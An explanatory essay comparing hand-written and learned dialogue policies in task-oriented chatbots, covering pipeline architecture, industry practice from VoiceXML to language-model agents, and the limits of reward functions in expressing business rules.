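# Hand-written and learned dialogue policies in task-oriented chatbots: control, reliability and the evidence

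## How a task-oriented chatbot decides what to do next

A task-oriented chatbot is a program that helps a person finish a particular job by talking or typing, such as booking a train, getting a refund or checking a bank balance. Unlike an open-ended conversation, the job has an end, and anyone can check afterwards whether the customer got the right ticket. The dialogue policy is the part of the program that chooses what to do next at every turn. The chatbot can ask for a missing detail, check one that it may have got wrong, look something up, make the booking or pass the customer to a member of staff.

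A builder can write a policy by hand, as rules, code or a flow (a graph of steps and conditions), or train one on data or by trial and error. Researchers have worked on trained policies since the late 1990s. Many companies still write theirs by hand, even though they buy machine-learned speech recognition and language understanding ready-made. Whether that is sensible depends on how much control over the bot's behaviour the builder keeps under each method, and on how many more bookings fail as a result of keeping it.

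### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a caller says, "I need a train from Cambridge to Norwich please." In the standard architecture described in the textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), this request passes through a chain of six components.

Speech recognition converts audio to text, usually as a ranked list of guesses. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, gives the example of a flight request where "Austin" heads the list with a confidence score of 0.80 and "Boston" follows at 0.05. For the train caller, the list might have "Norwich" at 0.80 and "Harwich" at 0.05. The score is a poor estimate of the probability that the guess is right. Williams's data from a telephone system at AT&T show that any cut-off accepts some wrong guesses and rejects some correct ones.

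Language understanding turns the text into an intent and its details. Here the intent is to book a train, and the details fill two "slots", departure and destination. Jurafsky and Martin write that most systems do this with a model trained on labelled sentences, though industrial ones often mix in rules.

The state tracker then merges the new details with those from earlier turns. After the caller's first sentence, the dialogue state has two stations, no day, no time and nothing confirmed. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) includes this same request as an example, with a confidence of about 0.91 for each station. Some trackers keep several possibilities at once. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe a tracker that spreads probability over all the possible states. If the caller repeats "Norwich"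 and it keeps appearing in the list of guesses, its probability rises, even if another station ranked first the first time.

The policy receives this state and returns an action. Young and colleagues write this as *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the state, *a* the action and π the policy. The action is still abstract at this point, such as requesting the day or confirming the destination. An explicit confirmation ("To Norwich, is that correct?") is easy for the caller to correct but slow and awkward, while an implicit one includes the station in the next question. Other actions go to the company's own software, to search the timetable or issue the ticket, and those are harder to undo. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable guess becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request.

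Language generation turns the abstract action into a sentence, often by filling in a template. For example, a request for the day becomes "What day would you like to travel?" Speech output then plays a recording, synthesises the words or mixes the two. When the caller answers, the process repeats.

Some newer voice systems merge several of these stages into one model that takes in and produces audio. Xu and colleagues say this makes the system faster and preserves tone of voice, which a transcript loses. They also point out that separate stages produce intermediate outputs that a builder can check for errors, if the builder can see them.

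### The same turn, decided four ways

The caller has named two stations and no day, and the recogniser's confidence in "Norwich" is 0.80. What should the bot do?

**In a hand-written flow**, the designer sets the bot's next action in advance. Jurafsky and Martin give a typical set of rules with three confidence thresholds: reject an utterance below the lowest, confirm explicitly above it, confirm implicitly above the middle one, and skip confirmation above the highest. If the upper two are set at 0.7 and 0.9 and the bot recognizes "Norwich" with a score of 0.80, it confirms the destination implicitly while asking for the next empty slot, the day. It asks, "What day do you want to travel to Norwich?" Every caller in the same state gets the same question. The drawback is that a designer can foresee only perhaps 100 or 1,000 situations, by Williams's estimate, while the number of possible ones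 is astronomically larger. This comparison slightly understates what designers can cover, since one rule such as "ask for the first empty slot" applies to a great many situations, but the rule will not be the best choice in all of them.

**A policy trained to imitate recorded dialogues** learns what to do next from what human operators did. In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) trained one language model to handle understanding, tracking, policy and generation. The model reads the conversation and writes the dialogue state. After a database search, it writes the next action and then the reply, basing each step on all the text before it. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded sequences more probable. The recordings came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations between people about topics such as trains, hotels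 and restaurants.

In one recorded conversation, a customer wants a train from Cambridge to London King's Cross, and the operator asks which day. In another, the customer wants to reach Cambridge on Wednesday, and the operator asks for an arrival time before finding out where the journey starts. A model trained on such records will probably ask the Norwich caller for the day, but only because operators usually did, since no one wrote a rule for it. The model also learns the errors in the records. One customer asks for a train "leaving on tuesday from norwich to cambridge", and the human-made label leaves out Tuesday. A policy that acted on that label would ask for a day the customer had already given.

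Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* that imitation training also fails to account for how a choice affects the rest of the conversation.

To train a policy with reinforcement learning, the builder supplies a list of possible actions and a score for how conversations turn out, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. Williams describes a small travel system with three cities, where the right ticket earns 10 points, the wrong ticket loses 10 and each question loses 1. Even this system has 1,944 possible states. Williams's software computed the policy from a probability model of callers and recognition errors. According to Kwan and colleagues, builders more commonly train the policy on a user simulator, a program that plays the customer.

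Nobody sets a confirmation threshold in such a system. The scores and the rate of recognition failures in training determine whether the bot confirms "Norwich" at a confidence of 0.80 or goes on to ask for the day. The builder has to run the policy to see which it does.

**A language-model agent** works from written instructions. The builder might write, "Ask for the day before you search. Read the journey back before you take payment." A large language model receives these instructions, the conversation so far and a list of functions in the company's software, such as ones that search for trains or issue tickets. It produces either a reply or a function call. The software runs any call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Xu and colleagues name ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning, actions and observations, as an influential precedent for this loop.

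The agent will most likely ask the Norwich caller for the day, perhaps along with the time, and the wording may differ on another run. Software executes a hand-written policy step by step. The agent's instructions closely resemble such a policy, but a learned model has to interpret them, and the builder cannot tell from the text alone what the model will do.

Each component of a chatbot can be learned or hand-written independently of the others. Many bots combine a neural speech recogniser with a policy made entirely of rules. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) assembled systems from interchangeable components and tested each on the same 1,000 tasks with a simulated customer. Their best system, which completed 80.9% of the tasks, combined a neural language-understanding model with a rule-based tracker, a hand-written policy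 and a generator that retrieves stored sentences. Replacing only the policy with one trained by reinforcement learning lowered success to 54.1%, while replacing only the generator with a neural one lowered it to 43.0%. The components date from 2020 and the customers were simulated, so these figures are a poor guide to how a policy trained today would perform with people. They do show how much a policy's score can depend on the other components.

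### Controllability, reliability and performance

Builders who prefer hand-written policies usually say that they want control. The word covers several abilities that do not always come together, and controllability here means how directly a builder can do each of these:

- **Prescribe a behaviour.** The bot always reads back the stations and the date before it takes payment.
- **Forbid a behaviour.** The bot never refunds more than £100 without a member of staff.
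- **Predict the effect of a change.** A builder who raises a confirmation threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 can tell which callers will hear a different question, and that nothing else will differ.
- **Trace an error.** A caller gets a ticket to Harwich, and the log shows that the recogniser ranked "Harwich" first.

Williams reproduces a real case of the last kind from the CMU Communicator, a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University. The bot asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The bot then asked whether the caller meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece. The caller said "Neither", got the same question again, gave in and said "Georgia", and finally asked to start over. The error is easy to find when the recognised words are printed beside each turn, but how to fix it is less obvious. Williams lists several possible repairs, including an explicit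 check on "Athens", a higher confidence requirement and a rule to ignore off-topic answers, and calls these difficult design questions.

Reliability is how often the system does the right thing, and a system can be easy to control without being reliable. For example, a flow with a fare mistyped too high will overcharge every caller on that route until someone corrects it. The flow is still highly controllable, because its builder can find and correct the line in a minute. Performance is how well the bot meets its users' goals, usually measured by the success rate, the share of conversations that meet the user's goal in full. A bot that transfers everyone travelling with a bicycle to a member of staff, as the company intends, is reliable by the company's rules, but it does not meet those callers' goal of booking a train.

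Developers of voice applications put robustness, readability and maintainable code ahead of performance, according to *From research to industry*, an account by the French telecoms company Orange. It reports that developers kept choosing simpler systems even though reinforcement learning had been able to halve dialogue failures.

### From phone menus to language models

The frame, a form with slots for the bot to fill, goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Telephone systems combined frames with menus. In 2000, a forum founded by AT&T, IBM, Lucent and Motorola released VoiceXML, a standard language for writing phone dialogues, and submitted it to W3C, the web's standards body. An example in the published specification (W3C, 2000) offers the caller coffee, tea, milk or nothing. It consists of a prompt, a pointer to a file of acceptable answers and an instruction to send the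 choice to a server. A call flow consists of many such pieces linked by conditions. According to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Issues VoiceXML 2.0 and Speech Recognition Grammar*, version 2.0 accepted touch-tone keys as well as speech.

Research had by then turned to treating dialogue policy as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads, with some probability, to a new state and earns a score. Kwan and colleagues date the first such treatment to 1997. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert argued that designing a dialogue is an optimisation problem and that algorithms can use data to search for the best strategy. These early models treated the tracked state as correct, which was a serious limitation with the speech recognisers of the time. Researchers therefore moved to models that track uncertainty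 about the state, like the tracker that Young and colleagues describe.

Neural networks came into use in the 2010s and could work from richer descriptions of the conversation. Most of the early successes were in a single domain, such as restaurants, and many of the algorithms performed poorly when one bot had to handle several domains. Companies meanwhile built on the older frame-based design. Jurafsky and Martin date its wide commercial use, in phone assistants such as Apple's Siri, to around 2010, more than thirty years after GUS.

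In 2023 researchers began testing general-purpose language models on the same tasks without training in the domain. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) reviews the results. People often rated GPT-4's replies as more helpful and natural than those of a fully trained pipeline. But the models sometimes mixed up dates or names when a conversation contained several, and a pipeline with an explicit dialogue state got these right. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

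*Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how voice assistants have also used language models to improve understanding and state tracking. A builder can do that and still keep a hand-written policy. The latest systems make it harder to keep the policy separate from the other parts. Xu and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, which combines audio understanding, speech generation and function calls in a shared model, and warn that such integration makes it harder to tell which part of a system was responsible for a decision.

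## Why builders say they prefer hand-written policies

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), Tim Paek asked whether companies were likely to use learned policies in the telephone systems they sold. Paek worked at Microsoft Research and had published on learned policies himself. Most of his doubts concern application developers, who build a system for a paying client and have to answer to that client afterwards. He did not survey any developers and describes his conclusions as opinions, but his reasons recur in later accounts from industry and are more specific than a general wish for control.

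### Paek's reasons

Training a policy requires a reward function, which sets scores like those for tickets and questions in Williams's travel system. Paek writes that a policy's behaviour is very sensitive to these scores and that people nearly always set them by intuition. Most application developers had little experience of optimisation, or even statistics, so he expected them to keep the default scores and later wonder why the system behaved as it did.

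If a railway wants its bot to read the date back more often, the developer of a hand-written flow can add a confirmation after the date. With a learned policy, the developer might raise the penalty for a wrong ticket, but has to guess by how much, and the bot may then start confirming stations more often too. Paek thought developers might do better to write rules they understood. Whether any reward could express exactly what the railway wants is a separate, mathematical question.

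Changing a learned policy after launch is harder still. If the railway discovers that callers with bicycles need different trains, the developer of a flow adds one question and one branch. In a learned policy, the bicycle is a new state variable, and Paek points out that the developer then has to learn the entire policy again. Retraining is less of an obstacle now because computing time has become much cheaper since 2006. But the new policy may also treat callers without bicycles differently, so someone has to check that it doesn't.

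Paek also imagines a client who tries the system and is puzzled by something it does after several exchanges. The developer has to fix that one action. This is fairly easy if the policy consists of conditional statements in code. In a learned policy, the action depends on the reward, the state variables, the probabilities of moving between states and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Changing that action may mean adjusting several of these, which takes expertise that most developers didn't have at the time.

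A cruder remedy is to overrule the learned policy by hand in that one situation. The policy is then no longer optimal for the data it learned from, but Paek doubts that this matters much if the developer only wanted a reasonable first draft. However, a developer who adds enough of these exceptions ends up maintaining a hand-written policy on top of the learned one.

Paek's evidence that developers would resist learned policies comes from speech recognition. A context-free grammar is a written set of patterns for the phrases a recogniser will accept, while a statistical language model estimates from data how likely each sequence of words is. Grammars were much more common in commercial systems, even though statistical models had been around longer. Paek argues that this was because developers knew how to change a grammar and could predict exactly what the change would do. He expected them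 to want at least as much control over the policy, because it decides everything the caller experiences.

The wide use of hand-written grammars is weak evidence that developers preferred control, because grammars also helped with speech recognition. Pieraccini and Huerta (2008) explain in *Where Do We Go from Here?* that combining a narrow question with a strict grammar gave high accuracy with the recognisers of the time. They also describe a case where the industry adopted a statistical method. Callers to a computer help desk often could not say whether their problem was with hardware, software or networking, so a menu was useless to them. Developers let these callers describe the problem in their own words and had a trained classifier assign it to one of a fixed set of categories. So developers would accept a statistical component when the hand-written one couldn't do the job, at least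 where they could still list every possible output.

Paek also argued for reinforcement learning. Writing rules by hand is slow and difficult. A learned policy can account for uncertainty about what the caller said, and an explicit objective lets developers measure whether a new feature helps. Even a developer who discarded the trained policy might learn from it how to write a better one by hand. He called the method the best hope of automating dialogue management.

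Paek concluded that learned policies were "probably not" ready for practical deployment, though he thought they could be one day. He believed developers would give up control only if they saw evidence that learned policies always beat their own, in every domain, a standard nobody applies to hand-written policies. He expected developers to want this evidence because a client may ask for a change that makes the system worse, and the developer could then show the client how much revenue the change would lose. Without it, the developer would have to defend an action that neither of them can explain.

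### A specification that the client can sign

Clients also made a more formal demand, which the industry calls voice user interface (VUI) completeness. Pieraccini and Huerta define this as the requirement that the designer specify the system's behaviour completely and explicitly for every situation that could arise in a call. "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour," they write. The caller must either complete the task as designed or reach a planned alternative, such as a transfer to an operator. Paek and Pieraccini (2008), in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, used this demand to judge what learned policies could offer commercial developers.

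The specification is a document with a graph of all the dialogue states and the conditions for moving between them, and tables that give the details of each state, including the exact wording of the prompts and the kinds of answer the system accepts. The client signs it and the developers build from it. According to Vaht's seminar presentation on Paek and Pieraccini's paper, which has the same title as the paper, developers must guarantee completeness to their customers, and the finished system must pass tests against the document.

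For the train bot, the table for the destination question might list what happens after silence, after an unknown station and after a third failed attempt. A tester can check these one at a time. The tester stays silent, compares the second prompt with the document word for word, then fails twice more and checks that an operator picks up. Any difference counts as a defect, even one that no caller would mind. The client and the developer can use these tests to settle whether the developer has delivered what the client paid for.

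A designer can meet the completeness requirement without listing every situation. Pieraccini and Huerta also allow the designer to specify behaviour for a class of situations, so a single "anything else" branch can cover everything the designer did not foresee. Even a bot that transferred every caller to an operator would be VUI-complete. The requirement protects a client from surprises, but a complete system can still fail a large share of its callers.

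A learned policy that has stopped learning and always takes its highest-scoring action will do the same thing whenever the state is the same. If there are only a few discrete states, the developer could give the client a list of every choice the policy makes. If the tracker spreads probability over many possible states, no such list can be complete, because the probabilities vary continuously. Unlike a hand-written flow, a list of choices also does not show the client why the bot asks one question before another.

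The graph also saves money. Pieraccini and Huerta explain that commercial tools follow the same structure as the specification so that developers can implement it directly. But the graph requires a lot of manual work. Vaht's slides describe writing a response to all possible user input as labour-intensive and error-prone, and note that call-flow graphs limit the kinds of conversation a system can have.

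The compromise in the slides is to leave the overall flow to the developer and automate small decisions inside it, such as when to confirm a detail or which of several prompts to play. In the case of prompts, this might satisfy a client because the client can approve every wording in advance, and training determines only which one a caller hears.

### Orange removes some of the obstacles

Researchers at Orange tried to address objections like Paek's. They gave two main reasons why industry had used reinforcement learning so little, apart from rare successes such as appointment scheduling on Orange's 1013 telephone service. First, choosing the state variables took scientific skill, since leaving out a relevant one leads to bad decisions and including too many makes learning very slow. Second, the reward was hard to define because a company often cannot tell whether a caller hung up satisfied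 or gave up.

In her doctoral research at Orange, Layla El Asri tried to spare the service designer both tasks. The designer still writes the service but leaves some choices open. When a caller to a restaurant finder says "I want a pizza", for example, the bot could read out a list of results, ask for an area or ask for a price range. All three are sensible, and it is hard to tell in advance which works best. The bot first chooses at random, so that the collected dialogues cover every option. Callers or experts then rate the dialogues.

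The software learns from these ratings to predict a call's quality using measurable features, such as its length and the number of times the recogniser rejected the caller's speech. That prediction replaces the hand-set reward. The software also reduces the states to fewer than 20 typical ones, so the designer can check what the policy does in each. El Asri's team applied the method to NASTIA, an appointment-scheduling system, and collected 1,734 dialogues that the users themselves rated.

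This answers much of Paek's case. The designer doesn't have to set a reward or choose state variables. They can read the resulting policy and have approved every action it can take. Yet Orange's application developers chose simpler code they could read and maintain. The algorithms needed heavy computation, and Orange would have had to build a way to run them in the background without interrupting the service. Orange's researchers concluded that they needed to talk more with the business units and find ways to add alternatives without making the code harder to read.

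The developers' choice is good evidence of what they wanted and of their constraints, but it cannot show that the simpler policies worked better for callers. Orange's own claim that reinforcement learning could halve dialogue failures suggests that they worked worse. The account does not include the number of developers who held this view or identify the trial that produced the halving, so both sides of the comparison are imprecise. But the conflict makes sense because developers have to maintain the code, while failed calls mostly affect the caller and the call centre.

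### What builders did in 2025 and 2026

Companies seldom publish how their chatbots work, so most evidence about current practice is indirect. *Approaches for Dialog Management in Conversational Agents* (Harms, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2019) compared the available tools and reported that most commercial task-oriented bots were based on hand-written, frame-based policies. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) and *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) described the industry similarly. According to the 2026 paper, the predominant design still matches each message to one of a fixed set of intents and uses a hand-written flow to determine the next step.

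None of them counted deployed bots. Bocklisch and colleagues work for Rasa, a chatbot platform company, and Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues work for Amity, an AI company in Bangkok. Both groups were presenting a replacement for the design they called predominant, and a replacement looks more valuable if the old design is widely used.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues add a legal motive that is mostly missing from Paek's account. In Thailand, a debt collector who reaches someone other than the debtor is not allowed to reveal the debt, so a bot has to establish who has answered before it says why it is calling. With a hand-written flow, a compliance officer can review every path before the first call. But each creditor has its own procedure and keeps revising it, so the developer has to write, test and maintain a separate flow for each. People on real calls also say things that the designer's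 paths don't cover.

Public code gives more direct evidence, though mostly about amateurs. For *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots*, Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) collected 5,271 distinct bots built with Rasa's open-source software and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Many did little or nothing beyond giving fixed replies. The researchers kept the 193 that met requirements such as English, a recent version of Rasa, working back-end code and at least one star from a user.

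These bots do not show how common hand-written policies are, because Rasa supports both hand-written and learned policies, and the 2025 study does not report how many bots relied on each. A builder can write "rules", which fix a path, or "stories", which are example conversations. Harms and colleagues describe Rasa's early policy as one that learns from examples. Rasa has also put its open-source version into maintenance mode, so the bots in the collection were built on an ageing product.

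Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2026) found 1,788 distinct bots for Google's Dialogflow on GitHub and selected 185 for *Assessing Task-based Chatbots*. Before removing duplicates, they had counted 2,501 bots for the free edition and only 94 for the edition Google sells to large businesses, which shows the gap between public code and commercial practice.

The best evidence on companies comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had language-model agents in production or pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 people.

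| What Pan and colleagues asked about | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows a workflow that people defined in advance | 16 teams (80%) | 20 interviews |
| Team uses models without further training | 14 teams (70%) | 20 interviews |
| Team uses a model trained by reinforcement learning for its task | 1 team (5%) | 20 interviews |
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
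| People write the instructions, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |

The one team that used reinforcement learning was working on scientific discovery. Others told the interviewers that further training took a lot of effort and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Paek made a similar point about relearning the whole policy, but now a supplier's new model can force the retraining. Written instructions don't avoid the problem entirely, since some teams kept old models running because their prompts and workflows broke on newer ones.

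The teams also said they limited their agents' freedom to keep them controllable and reliable. Agents that dealt with outside customers had especially tight limits, including fixed sequences of actions and human approval at critical steps. Only 29 respondents ranked their difficulties. Of those, 38% put technical performance first, which includes reliability, and 17% put compliance and user trust first.

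A predefined workflow differs slightly from a hand-written policy in the older sense, because a learned model can make the smaller decisions within each step. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. People wrote that order, but the model works out how to complete each step.

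Most of these systems were not chatbots. Fifteen of the 20 could work without an immediate reply, on jobs such as sorting software incidents. Speed matters much more in a live conversation, and the need for it may push builders towards training. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had adapted a model's weights. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts, and they warn against reading their percentages as estimates of how common each practice is. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones the teams were using, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Better models may make builders more willing to loosen the workflow, but builders who train a model still have to retrain at every upgrade.

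### What platform makers recommend

Companies that sell chatbot platforms now offer both language models and written flows. Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* says that Dialogflow CX always uses a language model to work out what the customer wants, and that this step can vary from one run to the next. Builders who use flows have complete control over what happens after that step. Google adds that flows take longer to design. It also offers "playbooks", in which a language model works from written instructions.

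Rasa is firmer about the division. In its guide *Thinking CALMly*, it tells builders to use language models to understand users and not to guess business logic. If a bank treats minors differently, for instance, the builder should write an explicit condition on age. In *Designing the Logic Behind Conversations*, Rasa explains that the model turns a message into commands, such as starting the money-transfer flow and setting the amount to 100, and that the flow determines the next step.

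Rasa's flows are less exhaustive than the call-flow graphs that Pieraccini and Huerta describe. The builder specifies what information to collect, which company systems to call and how to branch on the results, but does not map every path a conversation could take. Built-in flows handle corrections, interruptions and changes of subject. The platform therefore does part of the work that once went into VUI completeness, and relies on a model to recognise when a customer is correcting something.

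Salesforce came to a similar position after selling a less restricted product. In the earlier version of its Agentforce platform, a language model made every decision during the conversation. Salesforce now says that the same request could lead to different actions on different runs, that agents lost information customers had already given, and that they sometimes returned to steps the customer had finished. It also says that companies in regulated industries could not show an auditor that a transaction had followed a given procedure. The version released in February 2026 lets builders write fixed logic alongside instructions for the model, and Salesforce advises them to use fixed logic by default.

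These companies know a lot about what goes wrong for their customers, and Salesforce's criticism of its own earlier design is more credible than criticism of a competitor's would be. But each company also sells a product meant to fix the problems it describes. When Rasa (2023) launched its current design, it promised "zero hallucination" and presented the control that flows provide as a reason to buy. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) argues that language models produce likely outcomes where businesses need guaranteed ones, then recommends three Salesforce products to be used together to provide that guarantee.

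Accounts differ on how far Salesforce has changed its mind about language models. In December 2025 The Information reported that its executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on them. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called this framing an oversimplification. Neither the quotation nor the rebuttal shows whether customers' bots completed more tasks after the change.

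## What a reward function can and cannot specify

Paek doubted that most developers could choose good scores for a reward function. Some rules are also mathematically impossible to produce with the kind of reward researchers normally use, whatever scores the developer chooses. One example is a railway's rule that its bot must read every journey back before taking payment.

### The Markov decision process

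Researchers describe the bot's job as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, such as "both stations known, day missing"
- a set of actions *A*, such as asking for the day or issuing the ticket
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), the score for taking action *a* in state *s*
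- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means assuming that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the conversation reached that state. If it matters that the caller has already turned down the 9.15 train, the state has to record the refusal.

The total reward for a conversation is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, and an optimal policy π has the highest expected total from every state. Paek points out that the discount γ can also represent the chance that a caller hangs up. If a caller leaves with probability 1 − γ at each turn, the bot may never receive the later rewards.

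For trackers that keep several possibilities at once, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations, the probability of each observation in each state, and a starting belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state. The policy now chooses its action from the belief. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Young and colleagues update it like this:

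*b′*(*s′*) = η · *P*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σₛ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts the probability of each new state from the old belief, the term before it multiplies that probability by the chance of the bot hearing what it heard in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the belief is 0.80 for Norwich and 0.20 for Harwich. The bot asks, "To Norwich, is that correct?" and the recogniser returns "yes", as it does for 95% of callers who want Norwich and 5% of those who don't. The products are 0.76 and 0.01, so after rescaling, the belief in Norwich is 0.987.

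The best total that the bot can expect from a belief, *V*(*b*), satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b′*) ]

Here *r*(*b*, *a*) is the average reward for the action over the states the caller might be in. The best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the beliefs it may lead to. A question can therefore be worth asking even though it takes up a turn now. Young and colleagues write that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, so software can only approximate the solution.

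### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used the reward that had become usual. The bot gets 20 points if it meets the user's goal and loses 1 for every turn, so an eight-turn conversation scores 12 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails. The discount factor was 0.99, so delaying the 20 points by a turn reduces the score by another 0.2, which is small enough to ignore in the example below.

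Young and colleagues include success and length in the reward because, they note, these are typically the most important predictors of user satisfaction. That supports including both, but it doesn't justify making one success worth 20 turns. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) used the same penalty of 1 per turn for their comparison systems, but gave them 80 points for success and −40 for failure.

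To see what these numbers do, suppose the bot has heard "Norwich" and has every other detail it needs. The probability that it heard correctly is *p*. It can book at once, or it can first ask the caller to confirm. Asking costs one turn. If the bot misheard, the caller corrects it, which costs one more turn, and the bot then books the right ticket. A correct booking earns *R* and a wrong one costs *F*. The expected scores are:

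- **Booking at once:** *pR* − (1 − *p*)*F*
- **Confirming first:** *R* − 1 − (1 − *p*)

Booking at once is better when its score is higher. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*R* + *F* − 1) > *R* + *F* − 2. As long as *R* + *F* is more than 1, this means:

*p* > 1 − 1/(*R* + *F* − 1)

| Success reward *R* | Wrong-booking penalty *F* | Bot books at once if *p* exceeds | At *p* = 0.80 | At *p* = 0.96 |
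|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.750 | Books | Books |
| 20 | 0 | 0.947 | Confirms | Books |
| 20 | 40 | 0.983 | Confirms | Confirms |
| 80 | 40 | 0.992 | Confirms | Confirms |

The second and fourth rows use the rewards from the two papers. If the probability that the bot has understood the caller is 0.96, it would issue a ticket immediately under one paper's rewards and ask for confirmation under the other's, though neither research team was trying to set a confirmation policy. The calculation also requires *p* to be a true probability, and the confidence scores in Williams's data were poor estimates of that probability.

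A higher penalty for wrong tickets also affects other questions, because *F* in the formula applies equally to a mistake in the departure station, the day or the number of passengers. The developer could set a different penalty for each kind of mistake, but would then have more numbers to balance. Takanobu and colleagues write that people often adjust a reward by hand until the policy behaves as they want. A developer who does this has the desired behaviour in mind from the start and is searching for numbers that produce it.

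### Why the bot never learns to confirm every time

The threshold in the formula gets closer to 1 as *R* and *F* grow, but it never reaches 1 for finite values. When *p* is exactly 1, booking at once earns *R* and confirming first earns *R* − 1, so an optimal policy skips the confirmation. The railway's rule requires it even when the bot has understood the caller perfectly.

If speech recognition is never certain enough for *p* to rise above 0.99, *R* = 20 and *F* = 82 are enough to make the bot confirm every time. This stops working once the railway installs a better recogniser or lets customers pick a station from a list on a screen, because *p* can then exceed 0.99. A very large penalty can also make the bot avoid booking at all. Suppose 2% of confirmed bookings are still wrong because callers say "yes" without listening. With *R* = 20 and *F* = 1,000, a confirmed booking has an expected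 score of 19.6 − 20 = −0.4, before counting turns. The best policy is then to end the call without a booking, if doing so carries no penalty.

Removing the per-turn penalty doesn't produce the rule either. At *p* = 1, the bot's expected reward would then be the same whether it confirmed once, ten times or not at all.

A penalty on the unconfirmed booking itself, whether or not the ticket turns out to be right, does work. If that penalty is *U*, then at *p* = 1 booking at once earns *R* − *U* and confirming still earns *R* − 1. Any *U* greater than 1 makes confirming better, and the advantage grows as *p* falls. The dialogue state has to record whether the caller has confirmed, and the developer has to know which bookings need it. The developer has then written the railway's rule as a number in the reward instead of a condition in the policy.

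*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if a list of permitted actions for each state defines it. One direction of the proof uses the same device as the penalty *U*, giving 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. A reward can therefore express any rule of the form "in this state, do only these things".

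Some rules that connect several choices cannot be written in this form. The paper's example is "always go in the same direction". For a chatbot, a similar rule might be that it can speak English or Welsh but must not switch during a call. If always speaking English and always speaking Welsh are both optimal policies, so is alternating between them, because each choice it makes is one that an optimal policy would make. Adding the language used so far to the state solves this. A reward also cannot make a random policy uniquely optimal. A company that wants to compare two prompts by playing each to exactly half its callers needs to program the split.

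In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the wider claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of numerical rewards. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

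One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable. Similarly, a company might allow its chatbot to skip confirming the station or the date, but not both. If confirming both, skipping only the station and skipping only the date all earn the same reward, then neither omission lowers the reward, so skipping both must earn the same too. The developer can instead penalise each omission slightly, which ranks all three acceptable policies above the bad one. But a bot that maximises this reward will always confirm both, so it will never use the shortcuts the company meant to allow.

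Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The algorithms need a complete model of the environment and a statement of which behaviour is acceptable. A chatbot developer who can supply both has already done much of the work of writing a policy.

For most company rules, these theorems are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. A reward can express "Never refund more than £100 without a member of staff" if the state includes the refund amount and whether a member of staff has approved it, because the rule only limits which actions are permitted in a given state. It is harder to notice that the usual reward omits the rule, and to add it without disrupting other behaviour.

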